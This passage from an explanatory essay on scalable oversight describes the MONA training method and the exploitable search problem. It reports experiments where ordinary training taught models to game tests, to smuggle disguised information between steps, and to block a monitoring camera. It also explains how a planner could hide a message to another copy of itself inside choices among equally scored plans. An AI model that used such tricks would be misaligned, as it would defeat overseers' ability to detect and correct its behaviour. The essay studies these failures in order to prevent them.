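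Under MONA, each step is credited only with its immediate reward. To keep the planner from becoming short-sighted, the overseer includes in that reward a judgement of how useful the step is likely to be later. Ana rates how sensible the choice of test seems when the planner makes it. If she knows nothing about the weather and gives both tests a 7, training does not favour the wet-year test. The 9 that the finished plan later receives affects only how the planner writes plans. MONA can thus prevent the planner from learning a trick that the overseer would not have detected.

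The proposal works only if the approval comes from the overseer's foresight. If Ana waited for the grade of the finished plan and then approved of whichever test had led to it, the first step would get credit for the final grade, just as before.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training rewards it for writing tests that are easy to pass.
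- A language model reviewed loan applications in two steps. Ordinary training rewards it for using the first step to pass on, in disguised form, information that the second step isn't supposed to use.
- A simulated agent pushed boxes around a grid in view of a camera that monitored the task. Ordinary training rewards it for blocking the camera.

Ordinary training produced the multi-step tricks, and MONA prevented them without any extra information about which behaviours were tricks. The two language-model settings are simple models of the problem, with only two steps each, but they show that the method can work when the overseer can't recognise the trick, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

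MONA gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Ordinary training can discover by trial and error that a strange first step leads to an excellent result, but MONA discourages the step unless the overseer already sees its promise. Christiano's approval-directed chess program had the same limit. A better overseer can recognize more of these promising steps, so MONA works well with amplification. Ana's helpers could advise her on which pumping test is likely to be useful, and their advice would only have to be good about the next step.

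But MONA doesn't stop a planner from exploiting the overseer within a single step. If Ana prefers the wet-year test because it is more recent, training will favour it. In most of the failures in the earlier experiments, the models misled their judges in this way, within single replies. Shorter steps would leave less room for persuasion, but the overseer would have to judge many more fragments and may find it hard to tell what each one contributes to the whole.

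### Choices that the grader leaves open

Even a grader that makes no mistakes may leave the planner a lot of freedom. Suppose 1,000 routes for a new water main are equally cheap, safe and reliable, and Ana's grader correctly gives them all the same score. If the planner has some other aim, it could always pick the route that best serves that aim, and no individual choice would look wrong. Twenty choices between two equally good options allow about a million different plans, enough to hide a 20-bit message to another copy of the planner.

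In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute named this the exploitable search problem. It matters most when a system does many small tasks, none of which could do much harm alone. A debate about whether a plan is correct won't reveal the problem, because the plan is correct. A planner with slightly wrong values could cause the problem, but Turner's evaluation-child wouldn't, because he wants only the grade.

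Picking at random among the plans that tie for the best score works if someone can list those plans or sample them fairly. Usually the planner itself has to produce them, and it could offer only those that also serve another purpose. The researchers instead proposed *unexploitable search*, a zero-sum game between AI systems, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They designed it so that, when both sides play as well as they can, the system doing the work can't use its choice among tied plans for another purpose. As with debate, the guarantee assumes ideal play, so developers would still have to train models that come close to it.
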